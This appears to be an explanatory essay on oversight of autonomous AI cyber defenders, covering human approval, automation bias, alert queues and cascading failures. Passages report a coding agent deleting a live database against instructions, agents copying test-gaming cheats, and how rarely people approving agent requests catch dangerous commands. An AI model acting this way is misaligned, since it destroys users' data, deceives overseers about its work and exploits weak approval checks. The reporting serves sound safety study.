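Protective software can also contain attack paths. The flaws Anthropic has made public include several in the antivirus program ClamAV and the network monitor Suricata, and one in Firecracker, which keeps virtual machines apart. Another, in the encryption library wolfSSL, would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. Credential Guard also depends on a software barrier, so a flaw in that barrier could expose the passwords behind it. Removing an account's unnecessary privileges or installing a spring-loaded valve adds no code for an attacker to exploit. When a company can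 choose, removing access is safer than guarding it with another program.

Defenders can use the same models to look for unintended routes before an attacker does. AISI spent two weeks using several of them to search a test copy of its own research platform for faulty settings. It found and fixed several real problems, including a cloud setting that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

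## Whether people can use the time they are given

Delays, isolation and well-built networks all give people more time to decide what to do. Supporters of human approval want a person to use that time to check each serious action before it happens. Their main reason is that people know things the software doesn't. An analyst who sees fifty unfamiliar administrator logins at midnight may remember that the company is moving its servers that night. The approver also has to answer for the decision, and Ghanem argues that people choose more carefully when they expect to justify their choices.

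A person may also notice that an apparent attack is not real. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported five American missile launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would begin with far more than five missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue more generally that AI copes with the kinds of variation in its training data, while a crisis is often unlike anything in the past. They think people are better at interpreting such events, but concede that stress and too much information narrow people's attention.

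Petrov had one decision to make and a few minutes to think about it. Analysts and system operators usually have many more decisions and sometimes much less time.

### What the rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can monitor them, override their output and stop them safely (European Commission, *Article 14*). Makers must also help overseers stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every action, but it is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

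These duties don't apply yet. Under amendments published on EUR-Lex, they start on 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A system on the market by then must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

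Many autonomous defenders will probably fall outside the rule. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples based on draft guidelines, classifies AI that only monitors a power grid's networks for cyberattacks as not high-risk. The software in that example alerts staff and is separate from the systems that run the grid. Regulators might consider a defender high-risk if it could disconnect a substation.

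CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, advises operators to limit AI's active control of physical equipment unless a human is in the loop. The agencies think language models "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions in these settings. They also think human review catches errors and keeps operators in practice for emergencies, but they warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and that false alarms distract operators and lead to further mistakes.

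### Mostly harmless alerts

False alarms are routine in security operations centres. In *99% False Positives* (2022), Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21. Many of them complained about the number of false alarms, but attributed most to real events with an innocent explanation, such as an administrator running an unusual script. Only someone who knows the organisation can dismiss such an alert. This supports the case for human judgement, but it also means that a more accurate detector wouldn't remove most of the work.

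Analysts often receive more alerts than they can handle. In a 2023 survey by Vectra AI, which sells detection software, 2,000 analysts estimated that their teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and that they could not deal with 67% of them. At three minutes per alert, handling them all would take more than nine people working at all times.

Rarity makes the remaining attacks harder to spot. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this effect of rarity in 2005, using images like those in baggage screening. People missed 7% of the objects they were looking for when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading alerts is a different task from searching an image, but an analyst who has dismissed hundreds of harmless alerts has a similar reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

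### Agreeing with the machine

Software that recommends a response reduces this workload, but people then check the evidence less. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked 80 students to monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator. Students without an automated aid responded to 97% of the events that needed a response. Students with an aid that was usually right responded to 59% of the events it failed to mention. They also followed its wrong instructions about 65% of the time, although accurate gauges showed that the instructions were wrong.

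Wrong automated advice also misleads experienced people, though less often. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms and ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were correct 80% of the time when the suggested rating was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and about 45%. These doctors weren't in a hurry and could examine the full image, so extra time alone would probably not have protected them.

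A machine's errors are especially dangerous when people trust it and must decide quickly. Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. On 23 March a battery destroyed one of them, a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar, and the battery received no signal identifying it as friendly. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British inquiry found that their training had emphasised reacting quickly and trusting the system rather than recognising false alarms. It also concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its course changed.

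On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the software displayed a missile that didn't exist, and a commander ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The people supervising it didn't realise that the order removed the last barrier to firing.

Both crews had good reason to hurry, since a real missile could have killed them. A US Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that the automatic settings were meant for heavy missile attacks. But Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of missions. As in a security operations centre, nearly everything the crews saw was harmless.

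### Approving requests from AI agents

The most direct recent evidence comes from programmers who use AI agents. An agent often needs approval before it runs a command or changes a file, so a programmer may see dozens of requests in a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding tool approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

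Anthropic therefore tested whether people notice a bad request. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

| | Dangerous commands caught |
|---|---|
| All testers | 13.6% (143 of 1,053) |
| Testers early in a session | About 17% |
| Testers after 50 or more requests | About 5% |
| Anthropic's automatic check | 89% (937 of 1,053) |

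Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because even fresh testers missed about five in six. The testers had less at stake than programmers usually do, since they weren't working on their own projects. The study also supported a product change that Anthropic wanted to make, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands the automatic check would have blocked. But these weaknesses can't easily explain such a large gap, and the automatic check didn't get worse as sessions went on.

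If people who approve containment did as badly, waiting for them would rarely be worthwhile. In the earlier example, where 74% of alerts were real, waiting for a perfect approver was justified if a mistaken action would do at least about three times the extra harm expected from the delay. That threshold rises to about 21 times if the approver catches 13.6% of mistakes, and to about 57 times if the approver catches 5%. Trained analysts may do better than the testers, so an organisation should measure their catch rate before relying on them.

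Many programmers who review code carefully still approve their agents' actions casually. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Knowing the risks didn't seem to help. Developers who were aware of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than the others, though they may have used agents more.

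Some requests don't give people enough information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but the file can contain any instructions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that actions that are ordinary on their own may be dangerous in combination. An agent that reads a customer list and later sends an email, for instance, may leak the list.

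Past approvals are also a poor guide to what software should be allowed to do in future. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit or fatigue instead of growing trust. A system that learned from such approvals to ask less often would treat a tired user's clicks as permission to act without asking.

### How a queue uses up warning time

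Even a careful reviewer can respond too late if other alerts are waiting. In the simplest standard model of a queue, alerts arrive at random at an average rate of λ per hour, and one reviewer clears an average of 20 per hour. The average time from an alert's arrival to the end of its review, in hours, is

1/(20 − λ)

In the worked example at the start, 27 minutes of warning minus 10 minutes for containment leaves 17 minutes for review. The same model gives the share of alerts that are not reviewed within that time.

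| Alerts per hour | Average time to finish a review (minutes) | Share that take longer than 17 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 6% |
| 15 | 12 | 24% |
| 18 | 30 | 57% |
| 19 | 60 | 75% |
| 20 or more | Grows without limit | Approaches 100% |

The average review takes three minutes, so at 18 alerts per hour an alert spends 27 of its 30 minutes waiting. Alerts that arrive at random come in bunches, and a reviewer who is busy 90% of the time has little spare time to clear one bunch before the next arrives. Going from 10 alerts per hour to 18 adds 24 minutes of waiting, which uses up most of the 29 minutes that the defender in the worked example gained by doubling the protection time.

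An attacker can supply the extra alerts. Suppose a company normally gets 10 per hour, and its reviewer takes three minutes to check each one. If an intruder triggers another 30 per hour with clumsy login attempts, the queue grows by 20 alerts per hour. If the real attack begins two hours later, the alert for it is behind about 40 others and waits two hours for review. The decoys cause this delay even if they don't fool the reviewer, who still has to check each one. Reviewing the most serious alerts first would help only until the attacker learned to trigger serious ones.

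Two remedies work well when the reviewer is nearly overloaded. At 18 alerts per hour, a second reviewer on the same queue cuts the average time from 30 minutes to just under 4. Software that reliably closes half the alerts cuts it to about 5.5 minutes, although nobody looks at the ones it closes. Reviewers can also shorten the queue by checking each alert less carefully. Managers may not notice the less careful checking, because the waiting time improves.

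### Making reviewers think first

Designers have tried to counter automation bias by making people think before they can agree. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three such designs with 199 people in 2021. Participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. In one design they had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, in another they had to decide before seeing it, and in the third they saw it only if they asked. As a group, the three designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice than designs that simply showed the advice with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so users might look for ways around them.

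Other experiments were less encouraging. In a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked some to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing an AI's opinion. Those radiologists agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. An approver who became equally reluctant to accept good and bad recommendations would prevent some mistaken containments but also let some attacks continue.

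Adding a second person may not help either. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events the automation missed and to follow its wrong instructions. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions but no better at noticing what the automation had missed. The two crew members worked together, so one could rely on the other. The AI Act's requirement that two people separately confirm an identification may work better, provided neither sees the other's answer first.

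Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explaining an AI's recommendations made people more likely to accept them, whether or not they were correct. CISA and its partners recommend explanations to help operators check AI output, but acknowledge that whether current explanation techniques are adequate for controlling physical equipment is an open question.

Forced pauses also lengthen queues. If a 30-second pause is added to every three-minute review, one reviewer clears about 17 alerts per hour instead of 20. At 15 alerts per hour, the average time to clear an alert, including the wait, rises from 12 minutes to 28. At 18 alerts per hour, the reviewer never catches up. A pause therefore makes sense only for a few decisions that are hard to undo. Asking for a judgement first may add less delay, since it didn't slow down the radiologists in Fogliato's study.

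Organisations can measure whether their reviewers are paying attention. Ghanem suggests planting known mistakes in the queue and comparing how often a reviewer overrides the machine with how often the machine is wrong. If a machine makes mistakes 1% of the time and a reviewer approves 300 proposals in a row, there is a 95% chance that at least one was a mistake. Planted mistakes may also keep reviewers alert, because in research Ghanem cites, people monitored a machine better when its reliability varied.

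Asking people to make larger decisions may help more than making them slow down. Users of Anthropic's tool reject 39% of its agents' plans but only 3% of requests for single actions. This may be partly because plans more often miss what the user wanted. But a plan is also easier to judge than a cryptic command, and users see far fewer plans. A security team could approve "isolate the accounts department and reset its passwords" once instead of approving 40 separate commands.

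### Which decisions suit which kind of oversight

Staff can approve each action, supervise a machine and override it, or set an action envelope that authorises certain actions in advance. The best choice depends mainly on how easily they can undo a mistake and how much time they have.

| Kind of oversight | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | A mistake is hard to undo, and there is time for a proper review | Shutting off a hospital's records server |
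| Supervision with override | Staff can undo a mistake, and have time to notice it before it does much harm | Gradually blocking suspicious outside addresses |
| Authorisation in advance | Staff can undo a mistake, but an attack would do its harm before anyone could review it | Isolating a laptop that is encrypting files |

Approval should be required rarely enough that reviewers can consider each request carefully. Sharma and Pursiainen reserve it for decisions with serious consequences, such as how to restore or reconfigure a service after a failure. Ghanem adds that the time available has to exceed the time a competent reviewer needs. That comparison should include time spent in the queue, because an action that takes three minutes to review doesn't fit into a ten-minute window if the reviewer is already half an hour behind.

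Supervision lets the machine act sooner, but the supervisor has to notice a problem and stop the machine before the harm is done. A stop button therefore does little against a mistake that takes effect in two seconds, but is more useful when mistakes accumulate, as when software wrongly blocks one customer after another. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend supervision for steady operation, when conditions are stable but a person may still need to take over.

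Supervisors can also check a sample of actions afterwards. Ghanem predicts that when there are many actions, this will catch more mistakes than asking someone to approve every one, but hasn't tested this. Suppose a machine takes 200 actions an hour and a reviewer can check 20 of them properly. If the reviewer finds 80% of the mistakes in those 20, they find 8% of all mistakes. That is better than the 5% that Anthropic's testers caught late in a session, but worse than their average of 13.6%. The organisation can also use the sample to estimate how often the machine is wrong, and narrow the envelope when that rate rises.

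Whoever authorises actions in advance has to set limits for circumstances they can only imagine. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, which found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation. For example, permission to isolate any office computer may be sensible in an ordinary week but harmful on payday. Expiry dates and regular reviews reduce this risk.

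None of these arrangements works well when an action is hard to undo and people have only seconds to decide, as the Patriot crews did. Such actions, including any retaliation against an attacker, belong outside the action envelope. For ordinary systems, engineers can often make the action reversible beforehand by keeping a tested backup. If a company cannot do this, it can try to give people more time to decide. For example, it can wait 24 hours before carrying out any command to delete all its backups, and telephone two managers, either of whom can cancel the command.

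## Whether autonomous defenders cause failures of their own

Software that isolates computers or locks accounts without human approval can itself do damage. It may cut off an innocent user, and many copies of it may make the same mistake at once. Defensive programs may also react to one another's actions, as trading programs did in the 2010 Flash Crash, and an attacker may trigger a defence on purpose. A safeguard against one of these failures may not prevent another.

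No flash crash among AI cyber defenders appears to have been recorded. This is only weakly reassuring, because there have been few chances for one. *SecODD*, a proposal for governing such software, says that fully unattended cyber defence is not yet ordinary practice (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026). Companies also have little reason to publicise cutting off their own staff. The evidence therefore comes mostly from a few experiments with AI agents and from older automatic systems.

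### A thousand innocent sessions a day

Suppose a company has a million login sessions a day, of which 10 are malicious. Its defensive software detects 99% of the malicious sessions, wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones, and cuts off every session it flags. It stops all 10 attacks on nine days out of ten. But it also cuts off about 1,000 innocent sessions every day, so only about 1% of the sessions it cuts off are malicious.

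The software may still be worth using despite that ratio. If each mistake costs $50 in lost work, a day's mistakes cost $50,000, or about $5,000 for each attack stopped, and many intrusions cost far more. But a single mistake could do more harm than the attacks if the session belongs to a nurse looking up a drug dose.

The company can narrow the rule or let each cutoff expire automatically. Suppose that only 2% of sessions use administrator tools, but 8 of the 10 attacks do. Suppose also that the help desk takes four hours to restore a session, while automatic expiry restores it after 15 minutes unless an analyst extends the cutoff.

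| Sessions the software may cut off | How access returns | Attacks cut off | Innocent sessions cut off | Hours of access lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Help desk | 10 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| All | Expiry | 10 | 1,000 | 250 |
| Administrator tools only | Help desk | 8 | 20 | 80 |
| Administrator tools only | Expiry | 8 | 20 | 5 |

Expiry alone removes most of the lost time, but it also lets attackers back in after 15 minutes unless an analyst has intervened. At three minutes per case, checking 1,010 cutoffs takes about 50 hours of work a day, so many would expire unchecked. The narrower rule leaves 28 cases, which one analyst can check in under an hour and a half, but it misses two more attacks.

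The narrower rule may do worse in practice, because administrators' ordinary work resembles an intrusion. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of their sessions, it would cut off the people who keep the company's systems running 200 times a day.

Knowing what staff have planned also prevents mistakes. Kang and colleagues imagine an agent that sees a server renaming large numbers of files, takes this for ransomware and isolates the server. The server was in the middle of an approved migration, and isolating it interrupts a service that customers use. Their action envelope therefore covers times as well as machines, data and actions. When information about planned changes is missing or out of date, the agent may only propose a response. They would also require two independent signs of ransomware before the agent isolates anything.

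### A defence that cost more than the attack

Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, compared the harm that automatic defenders prevent with the harm they cause. They built a test network of 37 virtual machines with simulated employees who sent email and opened files, and ran an automated attacker in it for two hours at a time. The defender checked for new alerts every 30 seconds and could shut a machine down or block its traffic to other parts of the network. The researchers counted harm for every machine the attacker controlled and every machine the defender made unavailable, for as long as either lasted.

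One defender followed a fixed rule and acted on every alert about a machine. Another was a policy trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, and a third was trained the same way but with 1% false alarms and 1% missed attack steps added. Five people experienced in analysing logs also tried the task. One version of the attacker went straight for the payroll server, and the other explored the network. The table gives average costs with the simulated employees present.

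| Defender | Direct attacker: total cost | Part due to the defence | Exploring attacker: total cost | Part due to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,883 | 0 | 10,875 | 0 |
| Fixed rule | 9,525 | 8,046 | 12,157 | 10,107 |
| Trained policy | 13,205 | 11,770 | 14,270 | 12,456 |
| Policy trained with errors | 5,812 | 4,157 | 8,597 | 5,565 |
| People | 2,956 | 815 | 2,875 | 1,069 |

Against the direct attacker, all three automatic defenders roughly halved the harm from the attack, but they caused more harm than they prevented. Against the exploring attacker, which reached more machines, only the policy trained with errors did better than no defence. Employees' ordinary work set off many of the false alarms. Against the direct attacker, the employees' presence raised the total harm under the automatic defenders by between 80% and 109%.

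These results depend on the scenario's prices, which put a high value on keeping machines available. The defenders also had no command to undo a shutdown, so each mistaken shutdown kept adding costs until the two hours ended. A rule that made shutdowns expire would have improved all the defenders' results. Five people are also too few for a precise comparison. But training with errors cut the cost of the defence by more than half against both attackers, which suggests that developers can make automatic defenders much less prone to overreacting.

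The tests also produced unintended side effects. The first version of the blocking command also stopped a machine from sending alerts to the monitoring system, so the defender could no longer monitor it. At first, the simulated employees could switch machines on, and they kept restarting the ones the defender had shut down.

### The same error on 8.5 million machines

A security supplier can send a faulty rule to all its customers, while a company that writes its own faulty rule mostly harms only itself. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers new rules for recognising attacks, and the rules crashed the computers. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates the update affected 8.5 million machines. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

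CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of rule that could check 21 pieces of information, when the program that applied the rules received only 20. Earlier rules of this type accepted any value for the 21st, so the program never tried to read it and testing didn't reveal the problem. One of the July rules required a particular value, so the program tried to read an item that didn't exist. Because CrowdStrike's software runs in the core of Windows, this crashed the whole computer.

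CrowdStrike already released new versions of its software in stages, first on its own computers, then to early adopters, then to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. In its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), CrowdStrike promised to start releasing rule updates in similar stages. The company withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it but didn't repair those that had crashed. Staff had to fix many of those by hand. By 29 July about 99% of the Windows computers running CrowdStrike's software were online again.

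If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of the machines it eventually affected, about 85,000, and then waited two hours, it would have withdrawn the update before the other 8.4 million received it. A first group of 0.1% would have limited the failure to about 8,500 machines. But staged releases delay protection. If a supplier releases an update to 0.1%, 1%, 10% and finally all of its customers, with two hours between stages, the last customers get it six hours after the first. That delay matters if the update contains rules for detecting an attack that is already spreading.

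Staged release also catches only errors that show up quickly, such as a rule that crashes computers within minutes. A rule that wrongly flags a quarterly backup of the accounts as data theft could pass every stage in July and then cut off accounts departments everywhere on 30 September.

The July update crashed computers rather than causing a wrong decision, and it didn't involve AI. But a faulty update to autonomous defenders could cause a similar outage by making them isolate healthy machines. CrowdStrike lists a surge in false detections among the problems its new stages should limit.

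### Safety rules that set one another off

Protective equipment on power grids has repeatedly disconnected customers or generators in ways nobody intended. The best-documented cases are from Virginia in 2024 and Spain and Portugal in 2025. Neither involved an attack or AI defenders, but both show how sensible automatic rules can combine badly.

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a high-voltage line in a part of Virginia with many data centres. Equipment on the line cut the power within a fraction of a second and then tried to restore it, since many faults on power lines clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so the initial fault and the attempts to restore power caused six brief voltage drops within 82 seconds, each to less than half the normal level. Many of the data centres were set to switch to backup power after three drops within a minute and stay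 on it until someone reconnected them by hand. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, found in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* that about 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared. Of that, 1,260 megawatts left at the third drop and did not return for hours.

The third drop came 16 seconds after the first. If the line's equipment had left at least 31 seconds between attempts, no minute would have contained three drops and this rule would not have acted. The data centres could also have treated all six drops as the single fault they were. Rules can combine in the same way on computer networks. For example, a phone may keep trying an old password after its owner has changed it, while the login server counts the failures and locks the account.

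The grid coped in 2024, but a larger event on 22 July 2026 included a chain reaction. According to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and several other states, data centres using 2,970 megawatts disconnected after an ordinary fault. With less power flowing, the voltage rose, which caused data centres using another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. PJM's operators brought supply and demand back within their limits in nine minutes.

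In Spain, the chain reaction on 28 April 2025 didn't stop. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, gives the sequence of events.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators supplying 355 megawatts disconnect near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect in several provinces |
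| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | Spain has lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco |

Generators can hold a grid's voltage down by absorbing *reactive power*, energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current system without doing useful work. If the voltage gets too high, protective equipment disconnects a generator to save it from damage. The generator then stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises further and the next generator disconnects. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes a blackout of this kind in which more than 50 million people lost electricity.

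In announcing the report, ENTSO-E (2026) attributes the blackout to many interacting factors. Some generators disconnected at voltages they should have withstood, and some did so without the short delay that lets a brief peak pass. Operators had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but they had to switch it on by hand and ran out of time. Automatic load shedding worked as designed but did not prevent the blackout, because engineers had designed it for a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage, as it did in Virginia.

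Whether such a chain dies out depends on how much further disconnection each disconnection causes. Suppose every megawatt that disconnects makes another k megawatts disconnect. If k is below one, then

total loss = first loss / (1 − k)

The total is twice the first loss when k is 0.5 and ten times the first loss when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the chain continues until nothing is left to disconnect. In Virginia in 2026, the second wave was about 0.37 times the size of the first, and no third wave followed. In Spain, each of the three main losses was larger than the one before.

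For cyber defenders, k would be the average number of further isolations that one isolation triggers. A company could estimate it by isolating a few machines in an exercise and counting how often other defences respond. The estimate might be too low for a real emergency, because k rises when systems are close to their limits. In Spain, for example, voltage had been climbing for about a minute before the first of the three losses.

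### Setting off a defence on purpose

An attacker can learn what triggers a defence and then trigger it deliberately. In the simplest case, a system locks an account after a few wrong passwords, so anyone who knows the username can lock the owner out. By doing this to many employees at once, an attacker can stop a company's work without breaking into anything.

Blocking internet addresses has a similar weakness. Thousands of people may share one address, for example on a mobile network, so a block aimed at one of them stops them all. Attackers can also forge the source address on some kinds of traffic. If they use the address of an important supplier, a defender that relies on it may cut that supplier off.

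Automatic expiry helps less when an attacker tricks the defender into locking something than when the defender makes an honest mistake. If a lock ends after 15 minutes, the attacker has to repeat the trick 96 times a day to keep it in place, which is easy for software.

Zhang and colleagues warn that skilled intruders can also tamper with monitoring data so that harmless behaviour looks malicious, causing an automatic defence to shut down its own organisation's services. Their test on recorded traffic didn't show how well their own system would resist this.

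Kang and colleagues work through a case in which one mistaken decision locks out a whole company. One-time login codes depend on accurate clocks. Maintenance disturbs the company's clocks, so many valid codes fail. A defensive agent mistakes the failures for an attack with stolen passwords and revokes everyone's credentials. An attacker might be able to provoke the same response by submitting many wrong codes.

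Kang and colleagues would bar the agent from company-wide revocation and require two people to approve any drastic action on accounts. The agent could still slow logins, ask for extra proof of identity, or block only the source of the failures. These measures inconvenience genuine users much less than a lockout does, so an attacker gains less by triggering them.

The safest trigger is one that an outsider cannot produce. Anyone on the internet can submit a wrong password, but only someone who already has access to a computer can copy passwords out of its memory. An attacker who deliberately sets off an alarm for memory copying has already compromised the computer, so isolating it is the right response anyway.

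### AI agents that provoke or copy one another

AI agents already take damaging actions by themselves. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. Lemkin reported that the agent described the loss as irreversible, but that restoring an earlier version worked. That case involved one agent and one customer, and there is much less evidence about what happens when several agents respond to each other.

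ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, describes a hypothetical fight between two AI agents. A company uses one to test its security by attacking its systems and the other to defend them. The defending agent mistakes an end-of-quarter backup for data theft and revokes an administrator's access. The attacking agent detects the change and switches to noisier methods to keep its foothold, which sets off more defensive actions. The exchange continues until it locks out legitimate users and stops the company's work.

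*Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026) simulates a milder form of this problem. Automatic rules restrict a software tool used by AI agents when that tool or a linked one starts to fail. In 23.4% of failures, one action set off at least two penalties within a minute. The penalties added up, and some tools lost all their permissions although nothing was seriously wrong with them. The Virginia data centres had made the same kind of error by counting one fault as six. Counting penalties with a common origin only once cut the rate of wrongful revocations from 4.1% to 1.8%.

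The simulated rules were still cautious. In 31.7% of cases where a restriction spread to another tool, that tool had shown no visible fault. The paper argues that this is justified because a missed failure would be far worse than a brief restriction. A restricted tool could still read data, and it regained its other powers at the next clean check.

Agents can also copy one another's bad behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct solution could pass it. The instructions forbade agents to write code that just produced the answer the test expected. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% did it anyway, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

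Catching a cheat didn't always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work. There, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept the share of cheats at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings.

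This is strong evidence that bad behaviour can spread between agents but weak evidence about cyber defence. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and about four-fifths of the 20,111 agents used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat in 84 trials. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Copying also helped the agents pass a test they couldn't pass honestly, whereas a defender gains nothing by copying a mistaken isolation unless its developers reward it for isolating machines.

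Defenders that share a log could still mislead one another. If one agent wrongly isolates a server and the log marks the incident as contained, other agents may conclude that similar servers are under attack. Several agents might then agree only because they all read the same entry. Developers could reduce this risk by having agents share the original evidence instead of their conclusions, and by marking an action as successful only after an independent check. Vaid's results suggest that the timing of the check matters. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted in the record.

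### Budgets, delays and ways back

An *action budget* limits how much defensive software may do in a given time. ISACA suggests reverting to manual control when an agent revokes more than a set number of accounts within a set number of minutes. The budget is probably the most useful safeguard, because it limits the harm whether the cause is a bad rule, a chain reaction or a trick. With a budget of 20 accounts, the agent that relied on the wrong clocks would have locked out 20 people instead of the whole company. Like a spending cap on AI agents, the budget has to cover all of a company's defenders together.

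A genuine large attack can exceed the budget, however. A worm that doubles every 8.5 seconds, as SQL Slammer did, would spread from one computer to 20 in about 37 seconds. An attacker could also use up the budget with decoys before the real attack. The people who then take over need options prepared in advance, such as a larger budget for one incident or a single command that cuts off a whole section of the network.

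Random delays keep many systems from acting at the same instant and are most useful for restoring service. NERC warns that large amounts of demand could upset the grid if they reconnect in an uncontrolled way, and a login server could have similar trouble if 1,000 computers return at once. If each computer waits a random time of up to ten minutes, fewer than two return per second on average. Delaying containment is riskier, because even 30 seconds is longer than the fastest recorded breakout. It makes sense mainly where one defender's action may remove the need for others to act.

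Using different rules or suppliers protects against common-mode failures such as the CrowdStrike outage, but it is less reliable against chain reactions. In Spain, some generators had more sensitive settings than the rules allowed, and when these disconnected, they raised the voltage for the rest. Varied thresholds can turn one sudden failure into a series of smaller ones, which helps only if something interrupts the series. Using several products also makes mistakes in the settings more likely, because staff have to understand and maintain each one.

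Expiry and rollback limit how long a mistake lasts, provided the affected system still works well enough to recover. Many of the computers that crashed in July 2024 did not, so recovery should not depend on the software that caused the problem. Kang and colleagues want operators to have at least two independent ways of halting an agent. They would also suspend an agent's authority to act if a rehearsal of the rollback failed or took too long.

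Spain's recovery supports their view that recovery should be rehearsed. Power Magazine reports that black starts failed in several regions, so engineers had to bring in electricity from neighbouring areas. Some regions waited as long as 16 hours. The expert panel recommends realistic restart tests every three years. A company can rehearse far more often than a national grid, for example by isolating and restoring one working server each month.

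## Whether automated defence can escalate a conflict between states

If defensive software mistakenly disables computers in another country, that country's government may take the mistake for an attack, whereas staff can usually restore computers that the software wrongly isolates within their own company. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, calls the worst case a *flash war*, by analogy with a flash crash. Machines on both sides would respond to each other so quickly that fighting would escalate before leaders could control it.

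Scharre argues that battlefields have no safeguard like a stock exchange's ability to halt trading, according to a summary by CNAS (2018), the think tank where he works. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he added that competition could push armies to automate even if they distrust the machines, because a slower force may lose to a faster one that makes worse decisions. He is thinking mainly of drone swarms and expects the change to take decades. Cyber defence already works at machine speed, but several more steps would have to follow before it started a conflict.

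### From a false trace to a crisis

Suppose criminals take over a hospital's server in country B and use it to attack a power company in country A.

1. Country A's defensive software traces the attack to the server and blames B's government.
2. The software disables the server without asking anyone, and the hospital loses its patient records.
3. B's software detects an intrusion from A and disables the computers it came from.
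4. A's software treats this as a second attack and responds more forcefully.
5. The leaders of both countries learn what has happened, and each has records showing an attack by the other.

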